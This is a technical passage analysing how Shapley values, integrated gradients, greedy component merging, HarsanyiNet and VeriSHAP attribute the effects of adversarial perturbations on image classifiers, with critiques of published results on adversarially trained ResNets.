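The argument that the remainder is of order 1/K assumes a smooth score, but a ReLU network's score is piecewise linear, with kinks where units switch on or off. Within each linear region, pixels do not interact, and the gradient gives the exact effect of a sub-pixel. Interactions come only from crossing kinks, and the gradient estimate is wrong only when a sub-pixel's step crosses one.

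Gradients sampled along the straight line can easily miss a narrow region where z changes. In the voting network, z changes only while the total rises by one vote. If the voters have 10^20 votes in total, that region is 10^−20 of the line, so almost any practical set of points would miss it and give every voter an attribution of zero. Comparing the sum of the attributions with z(N) − z(∅), as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, would reveal the error.

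Attributions that add up to the correct total can still be inaccurate for single pixels. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed integrated gradients exactly by finding every point where the straight line enters a new linear region. The gradient is constant between two such points, so each piece contributes its gradient times its length. On three networks for small colour images, the usual approximation, which sums gradients at sampled points, had an average relative error of 25 to 45 percent, even with enough points for the attributions to nearly add up to the correct total. The trapezoidal rule, which gives the two endpoints half the weight of the other points, was more accurate with fewer points.

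Their lines started from a black image. The line from x to x + d is much shorter and probably crosses fewer kinks, so the errors may be smaller for adversarial perturbations. The exact method takes polynomial time for a fixed number of layers, and it often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. It could replace the random coalitions if the goal were to compute integrated gradients, but then the merging interactions would be exactly zero wherever the gradient exists along the line.

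A kink can also run along the whole line. Let z be the minimum of a and b, which a ReLU network can compute as a − ReLU(a − b). Since a and b are equal on the straight line, the gradient does not exist anywhere on it. Software usually sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, which gives A the full value of 1 and B nothing. Writing the same function as b − ReLU(b − a) gives the opposite result. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that the points without a gradient have zero volume in the input space, and this function meets that condition. Lundstrom and colleagues assume that the gradient exists almost everywhere on the path itself, which excludes this function.

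Random coalitions of sub-pixels avoid this problem because most of them contain slightly more of one pixel than of the other, so both pixels get estimates close to 1/2. The interactions need not disappear either. If z is the minimum of a, b and c, each pixel has value 1/3 by symmetry for every K, and merging A and B leaves two symmetric players with 1/2 each. With exact changes, the merging interaction therefore stays at −1/6 for every K, whereas for the product abc it shrinks to −1/(6K). The two scores give every coalition of whole pixels the same worth and differ only when pixels are partly applied.

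A trained network is unlikely to have a kink exactly along the line. But for moderate K, random coalitions are spread widely around the line, so a kink that runs close to it has a similar effect. In a deep network with many such kinks, the interactions might start to shrink in proportion to 1/K only when K is very large.

Replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth function of similar shape, removes the kinks. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses this replacement for Integrated Hessians, which extends integrated gradients to second derivatives to measure pairwise interactions. For a single softplus unit with d inputs, the number of points needed for an error of ε is at most of order dβ²/ε, where a larger β brings the curve closer to ReLU. A smoother replacement needs fewer points, but it makes the analysed network differ more from the one that the attack fooled.

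## Building components by greedy merging

The sub-pixel method estimates how strongly a given group of perturbation pixels interacts, but the groups must be chosen separately. Wang and colleagues built them by merging neighbouring super-pixels in fours and repeating this with the resulting groups until each had 64 members. These components lay on the pictured object more often in adversarially trained networks, whose training data included perturbed images, than in normally trained ones.

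### One round of merging

At the start, every block of 4 by 4 pixels is a component of its own. Each round then has six steps:

1. Estimate the value of every current component as a player in the score game.
2. Choose groups of four neighbouring components at random as candidates.
3. Estimate each candidate's value as a single player and subtract the values of its four members. The result is the candidate's merging interaction.
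4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the candidates cover more than 90 percent of the components.
5. Set the threshold γ so that the absolute interaction of 20 percent of the candidates exceeds it in the first round, and of 50 percent in later rounds.
6. Merge the candidate with the largest absolute interaction, then the next largest that doesn't overlap it, and so on down to the threshold.

Components grow over three rounds, from 1 super-pixel to 4, 16 and then 64. The paper gives no unit for the final size of 64, but if the unit were pixels, one round would be enough and the 50 percent threshold would never apply. A finished component has the area of a 32 by 32 pixel square, about 2 percent of a 224 by 224 image.

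Many super-pixels never become part of a finished component. If candidates did not overlap, only 20% × 50% × 50% = 5% of the super-pixels would remain after three rounds, enough for two components. Overlapping candidates can cover more of the image. Wang and colleagues show five components on a photograph of a girl, which at this image size would contain about 10 percent of the perturbation. In their formulas for later rounds, they list only the remaining components as players. If all other perturbation pixels are absent, those rounds analyse a partial perturbation that may not fool the network.

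Because the thresholds are relative, a nearly linear network, whose pixels barely interact, could give about as many components as a strongly nonlinear one.

### What greedy selection can miss

Taking the strongest candidate first can block a better combination. Suppose eight super-pixels lie in a row, and the candidates 1–4, 3–6 and 5–8 have absolute interactions of 4, 5 and 4. The algorithm merges 3–6, which rules out the other two because it overlaps both, so the total is 5. Merging 1–4 and 5–8 instead would give a total of 8 and use all eight super-pixels.

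In a single round, greedy merging always achieves a sum of absolute interactions that is at least a quarter of the best possible sum. Each merged candidate has four members, so it can block at most four candidates that don't overlap one another, and none of these is stronger than the merged one. Wang and colleagues don't state this sum, or any other quantity, as their objective.

Later rounds never split a group, so early mistakes are permanent. In the earlier example of four pixels that succeed only together, the algorithm would merge three of them with an ineffective neighbour, because the complete group's exact merging interaction is zero. The fourth pixel would then belong to no component, unless it also interacted with other pixels.

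### Evaluating many candidates in one game

Merging a candidate changes the players of the game, so each candidate would normally need a separate game. There are about as many candidates as components. For 3,136 super-pixels, evaluating all candidates this way would take about 3,136 × 3,132 × KT passes through the network, with K sub-pixels per pixel and T random coalitions per size as before.

Wang and colleagues instead merge half of the components in each game. They group 1,568 super-pixels into 392 candidates and keep the other 1,568 separate, which leaves 1,960 players. Each gradient gives estimates for all players, so one game takes 1,960 × KT passes. Eight games give 3,136 candidate evaluations and take 5 × 3,136 × KT passes, about 626 times fewer than before. With K = T = 10 and 1,000 passes per second, this takes 26 minutes instead of 11 days.

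Merging more components per game saves more computation:

| Super-pixels merged per game | Games | Players per game | Passes, divided by KT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (one candidate) | 3,136 | 3,133 | 9.8 million |
| 784 (a quarter) | 16 | 2,548 | 40,768 |
| 1,568 (half) | 8 | 1,960 | 15,680 |
| 3,136 (all) | 4 | 784 | 3,136 |

For the third row, Wang and colleagues' simplified formula gives 4 × 3,136 × KT passes, but multiplying the number of games by the number of players gives 5 × 3,136 × KT. The difference does not affect how the number of passes grows. Estimating the separate values in step 1 adds another 3,136 × KT passes. Later rounds need far fewer passes because each starts with at most a quarter as many components as the one before.

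If the candidates are two-by-two squares, eight planned games can cover all of them. The squares form four tilings of the grid, with the first square starting at the corner, one column in, one row down, or both. Each game covers half of a tiling.

With random groups, some squares appear repeatedly and others never do. Each square has about a 1/8 chance of appearing in a given game, so about a third of the squares are missing after eight games. The 90 percent rule can end the search sooner. If each game merges a random half of the components, about 94 percent of the components have been in at least one candidate after four games, but only about 41 percent of the possible squares have been evaluated. The search may therefore end without evaluating the strongest group in the image.

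Shared games are hard to combine with the stabilising measure described earlier, which always keeps the nearest component of every member of a candidate present. A coalition used for 392 candidates would then have to contain the nearest components of all their members, leaving far fewer components to vary. If each candidate had its own coalitions, most of the saving from sharing would disappear. The paper does not explain how it combined shared games with this measure.

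### How other mergers change a candidate's interaction

In a shared game, a candidate's value depends on which other groups have been merged. In the earlier game, A, B and C are all necessary, and each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Suppose one candidate contains A and three ineffective pixels, and another contains B, C and two ineffective pixels.

If the algorithm merges only A's candidate, its value is 1/3 and its interaction is zero, as it should be for a group with a single effective pixel. If it merges both candidates in the same game, the game has two necessary players worth 1/2 each. The interactions are then:

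- A's candidate: 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6
- the candidate with B and C: 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6

Both have the same absolute value, so the algorithm can't distinguish the group with two cooperating pixels from the group with one. The interaction of A's candidate comes entirely from merging B and C elsewhere. The values in both games have the same total by the efficiency property, so any value one player loses through the mergers must go to other players.

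These values are exact, and the sub-pixel estimate would shrink them. The dependence on other mergers might average out if each candidate appeared in many games with different partners, but over eight games a candidate appears only once on average.

### The locality assumption

Wang and colleagues justify both the shared games and the restriction to neighbours by a "local property", meaning that distant pixels have little influence on one another's contributions. They cite *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), which uses this idea to approximate Shapley values. L-Shapley computes a pixel's value using only coalitions of pixels within k steps of it on the grid. C-Shapley further restricts these coalitions to connected groups. L-Shapley takes about 16 evaluations per pixel for k = 1 and about 65,000 for k = 2.

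Chen and colleagues prove that the error is small if distant pixels provide almost no further information about a pixel once we know some of its neighbours, whether or not we also know the model's output. If the remaining dependence is at most ε, the average error is at most 4ε for L-Shapley and, under an additional condition on connected groups, at most 6ε for C-Shapley.

This theorem doesn't cover the score game, because the theorem averages over the values absent inputs could take, whereas the score game resets them to the original image. Whether two perturbation pixels interact in the score game depends on the network, not on how pixels vary together in a dataset. If z rises only when two pixels on opposite sides of the image are both applied, each pixel's Shapley value is half the rise. L-Shapley would give both a value of zero, because neither pixel is in the other's neighbourhood.

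The experimental support is also limited. Chen and colleagues tested C-Shapley on images of handwritten 3s and 8s and small photographs of deer and horses. Hiding the pixels it ranked highest lowered the predicted category's score more than hiding the pixels competing methods chose. This result shows the ranking was useful, but it doesn't measure how strongly distant pixels interact. The researchers didn't test L-Shapley on images because its 16 evaluations per pixel exceeded their computing budget.

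Wang and colleagues apply the assumption strictly to the components but less strictly to the context, where distant pixels stay in the game, though partly in blocks. A compact component of 64 super-pixels is only 32 pixels wide, so two distant pixels that work only together will usually end up in different components, or in none.

*Towards a Unified Game-Theoretic View of Adversarial Perturbations and Robustness* reports that attacks mainly affect high-order interactions, which occur when many other inputs are present. This makes the assumption less plausible but does not refute it. If two pixels reinforce each other only when all their immediate neighbours are also perturbed, the effect is rare when a few other pixels are perturbed at random and common when many are, even though distant pixels have no influence on it.

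### Components in normally and adversarially trained networks

Wang and colleagues decomposed L2 perturbations for the image classifiers ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. They trained one version of each network normally and another adversarially, on Pascal VOC and on photographs of 10 bird species from CUB200. They cropped all images to the object's bounding box.

They counted a component as foreground if more of its pixels lay on the object than on the background. The table gives the percentage of foreground components:

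| Network | Pascal VOC, normal | Pascal VOC, adversarial | CUB200, normal | CUB200, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55.6 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 66.2 | 85.7 | 69.0 | 78.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 60.8 | 89.2 | 62.6 | 84.9 |

They also removed each component from the full perturbation and measured how much the true category's score and the target's score changed. If the true category's score changed more, they classified the component as mainly lowering that score. The percentages of such components were:

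| Network | Pascal VOC, normal | Pascal VOC, adversarial | CUB200, normal | CUB200, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 34.9 | 55.3 | 62.8 | 77.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 43.8 | 63.1 | 44.0 | 68.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.6 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 82.8 |

Adversarial training raised the percentage in all twelve comparisons, by 10 to 35 points. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent increase, although the tables don't include the number of images or a margin of error. If each network had 100 independent components, the standard error of a difference would be about 6 points, but components from the same image are probably not independent.

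The components did not match visual concepts. One component in the photograph of the girl covered her neck, her hair and other areas with no obvious meaning. The fixed component size alone could cause this mismatch. An eye may be much smaller than a component and a horse's body much larger, so even a network that treated each as a unit would not produce components of the right size.

### Other explanations for the foreground result

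The object may fill more than half of the image after cropping, in which case randomly placed groups would often count as foreground too. The 56 to 69 percent for normally trained networks could therefore be close to chance. Wang and colleagues don't report running the algorithm with random groups of the same size, which would show how close. Chance placement can't explain the increase after adversarial training if both versions of a network were tested on the same images.

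However, the increase could come from the perturbation's location rather than its interactions. Wang and colleagues cite findings by Tsipras and colleagues and by Etmann and colleagues that robust networks have more interpretable saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to each pixel. If an adversarially trained network responds mainly to pixels on the object, an L2 perturbation will be concentrated there.

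The algorithm then favours the same area, because it selects candidates by the absolute size of their interactions. Real interactions and sampling noise both tend to be larger where the perturbation and the gradients are large. Even if no pixels interacted, candidates on the object would exceed the threshold most often, because their estimates would be the noisiest.

A simple check is to measure what share of the perturbation's squared L2 norm lies on the object for each network. If this share rises as much as the share of foreground components, the components add little to what the perturbation already shows. The comparison should also use the average share of each component that lies on the object, because under the majority rule, moving every component from 48 to 52 percent foreground would raise the reported figure from 0 to 100 percent.

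The classification by score has a similar weakness because it uses absolute changes. A component that raises the true category's score by 1 and the target's by 0.5 is classified as mainly lowering the true category's score, even though it works against the attack. The classification also uses only one context, in which all other perturbation pixels are present. Because Shapley values are linear, a component's value could instead be split into its effects on the two scores across all contexts.

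The result may not depend on components. Adversarial training might make successful attacks lower the true category's score more and raise the target's less. Comparing the network's scores on the original and fully perturbed images would test this without any decomposition.

### Whether robust networks rely on the foreground

Wang and colleagues say that their results "explain and verify" that adversarially trained networks focus mainly on the foreground. Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) used images with hand-drawn object outlines and added random noise to either the object or the background. They measured relative foreground sensitivity, which is the accuracy with a noisy background minus the accuracy with a noisy object, divided by the largest difference possible given the average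 of the two accuracies. For example, a network with 80 percent accuracy when the background is noisy and 60 percent when the object is noisy has a sensitivity of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of any model group they tested, well below normally trained ResNets. They also used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, to highlight the regions that influenced each prediction, but these regions overlapped the objects to a similar extent in all groups. The location of an attribution was therefore a poor guide to what a network relied on, and the same could be true of perturbation components.

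In a larger comparison, *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) replaced image backgrounds to test 20 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They measured how much accuracy fell when an object's new background came from a random category instead of the object's own. Accuracy fell more than in normally trained networks for nine of the ten networks trained against L2 attacks and five of the ten trained against L-infinity attacks. In the worst case they highlight, accuracy fell by 18.9 percent of its initial value, compared with 9.7 percent for the normally trained ResNet-50.

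They explain the difference between the two kinds of training with a linear model. If the model also uses the background, an L2 attacker has to spread a limited perturbation over more features, so relying on the background makes the model more robust. An L-infinity attacker can change the background without changing the object any less, so this benefit arises only when the background features have a larger scale than the object features. Wang and colleagues' training formula limits the L-infinity size of perturbations, and the evidence that this kind of training leads to background reliance is weaker.

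Both sets of results could be correct. Random noise and new backgrounds test how a network responds to large, unoptimised changes, while perturbation components describe small changes that an attacker has optimised. A network could depend heavily on backgrounds and still be easiest to attack through the object. Foreground components therefore do not verify that a network focuses on the foreground.

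### Reproducing the decomposition

Wang and colleagues' paper does not link to any code, and no independent replication seems to have been published. Besides K and T, anyone reimplementing the method would have to choose what counts as a neighbour once there are gaps between components, and what happens to the pixels left out of earlier rounds. *Towards a Unified Game-Theoretic View of Adversarial Perturbations and Robustness* provides code for related work on interactions of different orders, which could serve as a starting point.

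Wang and colleagues report no comparison of their estimates with exact values, but a small test could show whether the estimates identify the right groups. If an image is divided into a 4 by 4 grid of large blocks, the score game has only 16 players and 65,536 coalitions, which take about a minute to evaluate at 1,000 images per second. The exact merging interactions of the nine two-by-two squares could then be compared with the sub-pixel estimates for different values of K and T, in both separate and shared games.

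## Cases where exact values or guaranteed bounds can be computed

Running the network on every coalition is practical for 16 players but not for 64. Exact values can still be computed for larger games if the score has a simple form or the network has a special design. The average interaction over all pairs of pixels is easy to compute for any network. For ordinary networks, VeriSHAP computes guaranteed bounds on each Shapley value by bounding the score for many coalitions at once.

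### Scores with only pairwise interactions

Suppose that z is a quadratic function of the image. Let g_i be its slope at pixel i on the original image. Let H_ij, an entry of the matrix H of second derivatives, be the rate at which this slope changes when pixel j changes. The worth of a coalition is then

z(S) = z(∅) + sum of d_i g_i over i in S + ½ × sum of d_i H_ij d_j over i and j in S

A single pixel has the dividend d_i g_i + ½ d_i² H_ii, a pair has d_i H_ij d_j, and all larger coalitions have dividends of zero. The Shapley value gives a pixel its own dividend and half of each pair's, so

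φ(i) = d_i g_i + ½ d_i (Hd)_i

where (Hd)_i is the sum of H_ij d_j over all pixels j.

For 150,528 pixels, H has about 22.7 billion entries, but the formula uses only the product Hd. Standard software computes Hd without storing H, in about the time of a few gradient passes. For a quadratic score, Hd is also the gradient at x + d minus the gradient at x. Pixel i's Shapley value is therefore d_i times the average of its gradients at x and x + d, so two gradient passes give the values of all pixels.

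The three-pixel example isn't quadratic, because all three pixels share a dividend of 3. With the multilinear formula used earlier, the two versions of the calculation give different errors:

| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact Shapley values | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| gradient and second derivatives at the original image | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| average of the gradients at both images | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 11.5 |

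Each pixel should receive 1 from the shared dividend, but the second row gives it 0 and the third gives it 1.5. Comparing each row's sum with z(N) − z(∅) = 10 takes two network runs and exposes both errors. A correct sum would not prove that the score is quadratic, because errors for different pixels can cancel.

For a quadratic score, integrated gradients equal the Shapley values because the gradient changes at a constant rate along the line from x to x + d. The merging interaction is zero for every group, as in any game with only pairwise interactions. The Shapley interaction index of a pair is d_i H_ij d_j, which can be nonzero, so only the index can be used to identify groups of pixels in this case.

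### Curvature in ReLU networks

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* uses a second-order approximation in its proofs, but for the classification loss instead of the score difference. It approximates the interaction between pixels i and j as d_i H_ij d_j, where H now contains the second derivatives of the loss, and sums all these terms. The sum includes each pixel's interaction with itself, d_i² H_ii, which the Shapley interaction index does not define.

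The paper's conclusion that the sum of interactions is never negative for the usual cross-entropy loss depends on these self-interaction terms. Suppose two pixels have d_i = 1, and the loss has a second derivative of 1 with respect to each pixel and a mixed derivative of −1. The sum with self-interactions is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, which the theorem allows. Without them the sum is negative, because the interaction between the two pixels is −1.

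The proofs also assume that the perturbation hardly changes which ReLU units are active. If no unit switches, the scores are linear in the perturbation, so all second derivatives of z are zero. The quadratic formula then reduces to φ(i) = d_i g_i, and the score game has no interactions. The loss still has interactions, but they come only from the softmax and logarithm applied to the scores.

This curvature changes a lot during an attack. With two categories, the loss is ln(1 + e^z), and its second derivative is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the wrong category. The second derivative is about 0.0009 at z = −7 and 0.25 at z = 0. If z rises linearly from −7 to 3, the loss rises by about 3.05, but a quadratic approximation at the original image gives a rise of only 0.05. The approximation fails here even though the network is linear. It suits tiny perturbations or images the network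 was already unsure about, but not a successful attack on a confident prediction.

A real perturbation usually switches some ReLU units on or off, and second derivatives at a single image cannot capture this. Suppose the score is z = ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the fractions of the perturbation applied at two pixels. The score is 1 if both pixels are fully perturbed and 0 if only one or neither is, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. But the slope and all second derivatives are zero at the original image, so the formula gives both pixels zero.

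Whole changes avoid the problem. If a game has no dividends above pairs, a pixel's Shapley value is the average of its effect when it joins first and its effect when it joins last:

φ(i) = ½ × ( z({i}) − z(∅) + z(N) − z(N∖{i}) )

The average contains half of each pair dividend, as it does when an order is paired with its reverse. Computing it for all n pixels takes 2n + 2 network runs, needs no derivatives and gives the correct 1/2 in the example. For 3,136 super-pixels, it takes 6,274 runs, or about six seconds at 1,000 images per second.

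### Whether interactions depend on context

In a quadratic game, the joint effect of two pixels is the same in every context. There is indirect evidence that this does not hold, even roughly, in real networks. Ren, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, averaged the joint effects at each context size and compared the results for original and attacked images across five types of image classifier, including ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. In normally trained networks, attacks mainly changed the joint effects in large contexts. If the output had been quadratic for both images, the attack would have changed the average joint effect by the same amount at every context size.

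But Ren and colleagues studied a different game, in which the players are the pixels of the image rather than the entries of the perturbation, and an absent pixel takes the average value over many images. Replacing pixels this way changes the image much more than removing a perturbation too small to see. The worth is also the logarithm of a probability, so softmax adds curvature. A network could therefore be nearly quadratic between x and x + d and still produce their result. A direct test would measure the joint effects of the same pairs of perturbation pixels in small and large contexts of the score game.

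*Proving Common Mechanisms* contains a similar tension, because it assumes a quadratic loss but also claims that interactions are much larger in large contexts than in small ones. Both cannot be true of the same loss if the interaction at each size is an average over contexts. The paper's decomposition of the total effect gives contexts of s pixels a weight of (n − 1 − s)/(n(n − 1)), which falls as s grows. For a quadratic loss with 64 players, contexts of up to 31 pixels would account for about 75 percent of the effect of all pairs.

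### The average interaction over all pairs

Computing the Shapley interaction index of a single pair is NP-hard, but Wang and colleagues, in their work on transferability, show that the average over all pairs is easy to compute:

average index = 1/(n − 1) × mean over i of ( z(N) − z(N∖{i}) − z({i}) + z(∅) )

The proof uses the fact that the index of i and j equals j's Shapley value when i is always present, minus j's Shapley value when i is always absent. By the efficiency property, the values with i present sum to z(N) − z({i}) over all players j other than i, and the values with i absent sum to z(N∖{i}) − z(∅). The difference between these sums is the expression in brackets. Dividing it by n − 1 gives i's average index with the other players, and averaging over i gives the result.

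In the three-pixel example, the brackets are 5 for A, 1 for B and 7 for C. Their mean is 13/3, and half of that is about 2.17, which is also the average of the three indices, −0.5, 5.5 and 1.5. The formula also gives the exact total for each pixel, such as −0.5 + 5.5 = 5 for A, but not which partners that total comes from, so it cannot replace the pairwise measurements needed to find components.

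A similar formula exists for the merging interaction, although Wang and colleagues do not give one. From the coefficients of the dividends, one can work out that a pixel's merging interactions with all other pixels add up to

2φ(i) − ( z({i}) − z(∅) ) − ( z(N) − z(N∖{i}) )

For A this is 8 − 2 − 7 = −1, which matches the sum of two interactions of −0.5. Because the expression contains φ(i), the total for one pixel is as hard to compute as its Shapley value. But the Shapley values of all pixels sum to z(N) − z(∅), so computing the average interaction over all pairs again takes only 2n + 2 runs.

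### Interaction and transferability

Wang and colleagues used the average index to study how perturbations transfer between networks. They tested two ResNets (34 and 152 layers) and two DenseNets (121 and 201 layers) on ImageNet. They made perturbations on each ResNet and tried them on both DenseNets, and vice versa, for eight combinations. *Proving Common Mechanisms*, a later version of the study, reports using 50 randomly chosen images.

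A perturbation's average interaction on the source network had a strong negative correlation with how much the perturbation raised the best wrong category's score relative to the true category's score on the other network. Each data point is an average over all test images for one setting of the attack. The perturbations were kept at the same L2 size across settings, because larger perturbations tend to have larger interactions.

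Averaging over images first can make a correlation look stronger because it removes the variation between images. The settings also change how a perturbation is spread over the pixels, which could affect both interaction and transfer. Wang and colleagues also report an intervention, which is stronger evidence than the correlation. Transfer improved significantly when they penalised interactions directly while making the perturbations.

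They begin their theoretical explanation with attacks that take many small steps, whose perturbations Xie and colleagues had earlier found in experiments to transfer less well. They prove that these perturbations usually have larger average interactions than one-step perturbations of similar strength, and suggest that strong interactions are a sign of overfitting to the source network.

*Proving Common Mechanisms* adds a more specific explanation, based on how evenly the source network scores the alternatives to the original class. Suppose the network considers "dog" the most likely alternative to "cat". An attack then tends to raise the score for "dog", which helps little against a network whose second choice is "horse". If the source network gives several alternatives similar scores, the perturbation has to work mainly by lowering the score for "cat", which is more likely to transfer. The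 paper proves that more balanced alternatives also mean smaller interactions, under the quadratic approximation and further assumptions. Balance would then affect both transfer and interactions, so the two would be correlated even if interactions did not themselves prevent transfer.

The average can also be low when interactions are strong. If half of the pairs have an index of 1 and the other half −1, the average is zero, as it is for a network without interactions. A low average therefore does not mean that a perturbation has no components.

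### Networks designed for exact Shapley values

HarsanyiNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a network whose exact Shapley values can be computed from its internal units after a single forward pass. It uses the fact that an input's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of Harsanyi dividends. Each unit computes a weighted sum of several "children", which are network inputs or units in earlier layers. It then sets the result to zero if any child is zero, and applies ReLU.

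An absent input has the value zero, so a unit can be active only if all the inputs that reach it, directly or through other units, are present. These inputs form its receptive field. If all of them are present, the unit's output is the same as for the full input. The receptive field is therefore the only coalition to which the unit gives a dividend, and that dividend is the unit's output. The network's output is a weighted sum of all units, so the Shapley value of input i is

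φ(i) = sum over all units whose receptive field contains i of  weight × output / size of the receptive field

Five units could reproduce the three-pixel example, apart from the constant −7. Their receptive fields, with outputs in parentheses, would be A (2), B (3), the pair A and B (2), the pair A and C (4), and all three pixels (3). With a weight of −1 for the unit covering A and B and 1 for the others, the formula gives the correct values of 4 for A, 3 for B and 3 for C.

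Chen and colleagues checked the method against enumeration on games with at most 12 players. For images, they chose 12 locations and left the rest unchanged. The method's errors were around 10^−7 or smaller, which is rounding error. On three tabular datasets, two fast approximations applied to the same networks had much larger errors, 0.27 to 0.53 for FastSHAP and 0.70 to 1.31 for DeepSHAP.

HarsanyiNet classified images well despite its special design. It reached 99.2 percent accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 89.3 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Shallow ShapNet, an earlier design that also gives exact values but allows interactions only among a few inputs, reached 40.2 percent on MNIST and 20.5 percent on CIFAR-10.

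HarsanyiNet can represent at most one non-zero dividend per receptive field. The CIFAR-10 version has ten blocks with 256 locations each. Units at the same location in a block share a receptive field, so at most 2,560 coalitions can have a non-zero dividend. Chen and colleagues argue that this is enough, because most of the dividends they measured in ordinary networks were close to zero.

For adversarial perturbations, the main limitation is that the method explains only networks built as HarsanyiNets. Someone who wants to understand an attack on a ResNet would have to train a HarsanyiNet instead, and the attack might work differently on it.

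HarsanyiNet also defines absent inputs differently from the score game, which causes a further problem. It sets them to zero, whereas the score game returns them to their original values. Subtracting the exact values for x from those for x + d would give differences that add up to the correct total, z(N) − z(∅), but these could give credit to inputs that the attacker never changed. Suppose a unit outputs the value of input 1 if inputs 1 and 2 are both non-zero. The original inputs are 1 and 1, and the attack changes the first to 2. The unit's output rises from 1 to 2, and each input's Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 1, so both receive half of the increase. In the score game, input 2 has no perturbation, so it receives nothing and input 1 receives the full increase.

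Computing exact Shapley values for the score game is NP-hard even when the network is a HarsanyiNet. If the original and perturbed values of every input are non-zero, the rule about zero inputs never takes effect in the first layer. Two units in that layer can then reproduce the voting network from the hardness proof, using an unperturbed input for the constants.

### How VeriSHAP bounds many coalitions at once

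*Verified SHAP*, by Boetius and colleagues, introduces VeriSHAP, a method that works with ordinary networks. It divides the coalitions into branches, each containing every coalition in which certain players are present and certain others are absent. For each branch, it finds a lower and an upper bound on player i's contribution and multiplies both by the branch's total weight in the Shapley formula. Player i's Shapley value must lie between the sum of the weighted lower bounds and the sum of the weighted upper bounds.

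If a branch fixes s players, r of them as present, its weight is

1 / ( (s + 1) × number of ways to choose r players from s )

This is the probability that, in a random order, exactly those r of the s players join before player i. This probability does not depend on the number of undecided players, so the method doesn't have to list the coalitions in a branch.

Pixel C in the three-pixel example contributes 0 to the empty coalition, 4 to A, 0 to B and 7 to A and B together. Before any split, the tightest bounds on its Shapley value are 0 and 7. Splitting on A gives two branches, each with a weight of 1/2. Without A, the contribution is always 0, so this branch needs no further splitting. With A, it is between 4 and 7, so C's value lies between 2 and 3.5. Splitting this second branch on B gives contributions of 4 and 7 with weights of 1/6 and 1/3, so C's exact value is 4/6 + 7/3 = 3. The choice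 of player affects how quickly the bounds tighten, since splitting on B first would have left a range of 0 to 5.5 after one step.

The limits come from bound propagation, a technique for proving that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(1 + 2a − 3b), where a and b each lie between 0 and 1. The sum in brackets lies between −2 and 3, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 3. In a branch where b is absent, the sum lies between 1 and 3, so the ReLU has no effect and the unit is linear throughout the branch. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives limits for the network's output.

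Simple intervals become loose after a few layers because they ignore that different units depend on the same inputs. VeriSHAP therefore uses CROWN-IBP, which also tracks linear upper and lower bounds and is exact for linear networks. After 400 seconds on Sonar, a dataset with 60 features, the bounds with CROWN-IBP extended at most 1.1 percent of the network's output on either side of their midpoint, compared with 28.8 percent for simple intervals.

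The method splits the branches that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty and discards those whose upper and lower bounds are equal. It can also bound the values of coalitions instead of one player's contributions, so that the same branches can be used for all players. In the worst case, it must still split until every branch contains a single coalition.

### What VeriSHAP solved

In one test, Boetius and colleagues divided an MNIST image of a 2 into an 8 by 8 grid and explained a small convolutional network's score for the category "4". They represented blocks absent from a coalition as black. VeriSHAP found the exact Shapley values of all 64 blocks in 34 seconds on one GPU. It took 512 rounds of up to 4,096 splits each, or about 2 million splits, a tiny fraction of the 2^64 possible coalitions. After 25 seconds, the bounds on the values were already tight enough to show which blocks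 mattered.

This worked because the score was constant across many coalitions. The black background of MNIST images probably explains much of that. Replacing a black block with black changes nothing, so the block is a dummy player. Far fewer than 64 players may have affected the score.

The results on tabular data varied more. The table shows the median time in seconds, over ten examples, until the bounds for every feature were within 10 percent of the network's output from their midpoint, within 1 percent, and equal. A dash means the method ran out of time (600 seconds) or memory.

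| Dataset | Features | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German | 20 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default | 23 | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto | 25 | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel | 27 | 37 | 322 | – |
| BreastCancer | 30 | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 269 | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 13 | – | – |

An optimised program that enumerates all coalitions was faster on the two smallest datasets, taking 4 and 9 seconds, but ran out of memory on all the others. On three further datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, VeriSHAP did not reach tight bounds. The number of features is therefore a poor predictor of difficulty.

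A margin of 10 percent is wide for a game with many players. If the values of 60 features add up to roughly the network's output, the average value is about 1.7 percent of that output, so bounds of 10 percent on either side can identify a few dominant features but cannot rank the rest.

For Mushroom networks with a single hidden layer of up to 32,768 units, the time needed to compute exact values grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. Boetius and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned similar decision boundaries, so the larger ones were no harder to divide into nearly linear parts. The time also depended on the type of unit. A ReLU network took 25 seconds, while networks with Swish and tanh units, which are smooth and curve everywhere, took 70 and 670 seconds respectively.

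### Tests of sampling methods against exact values

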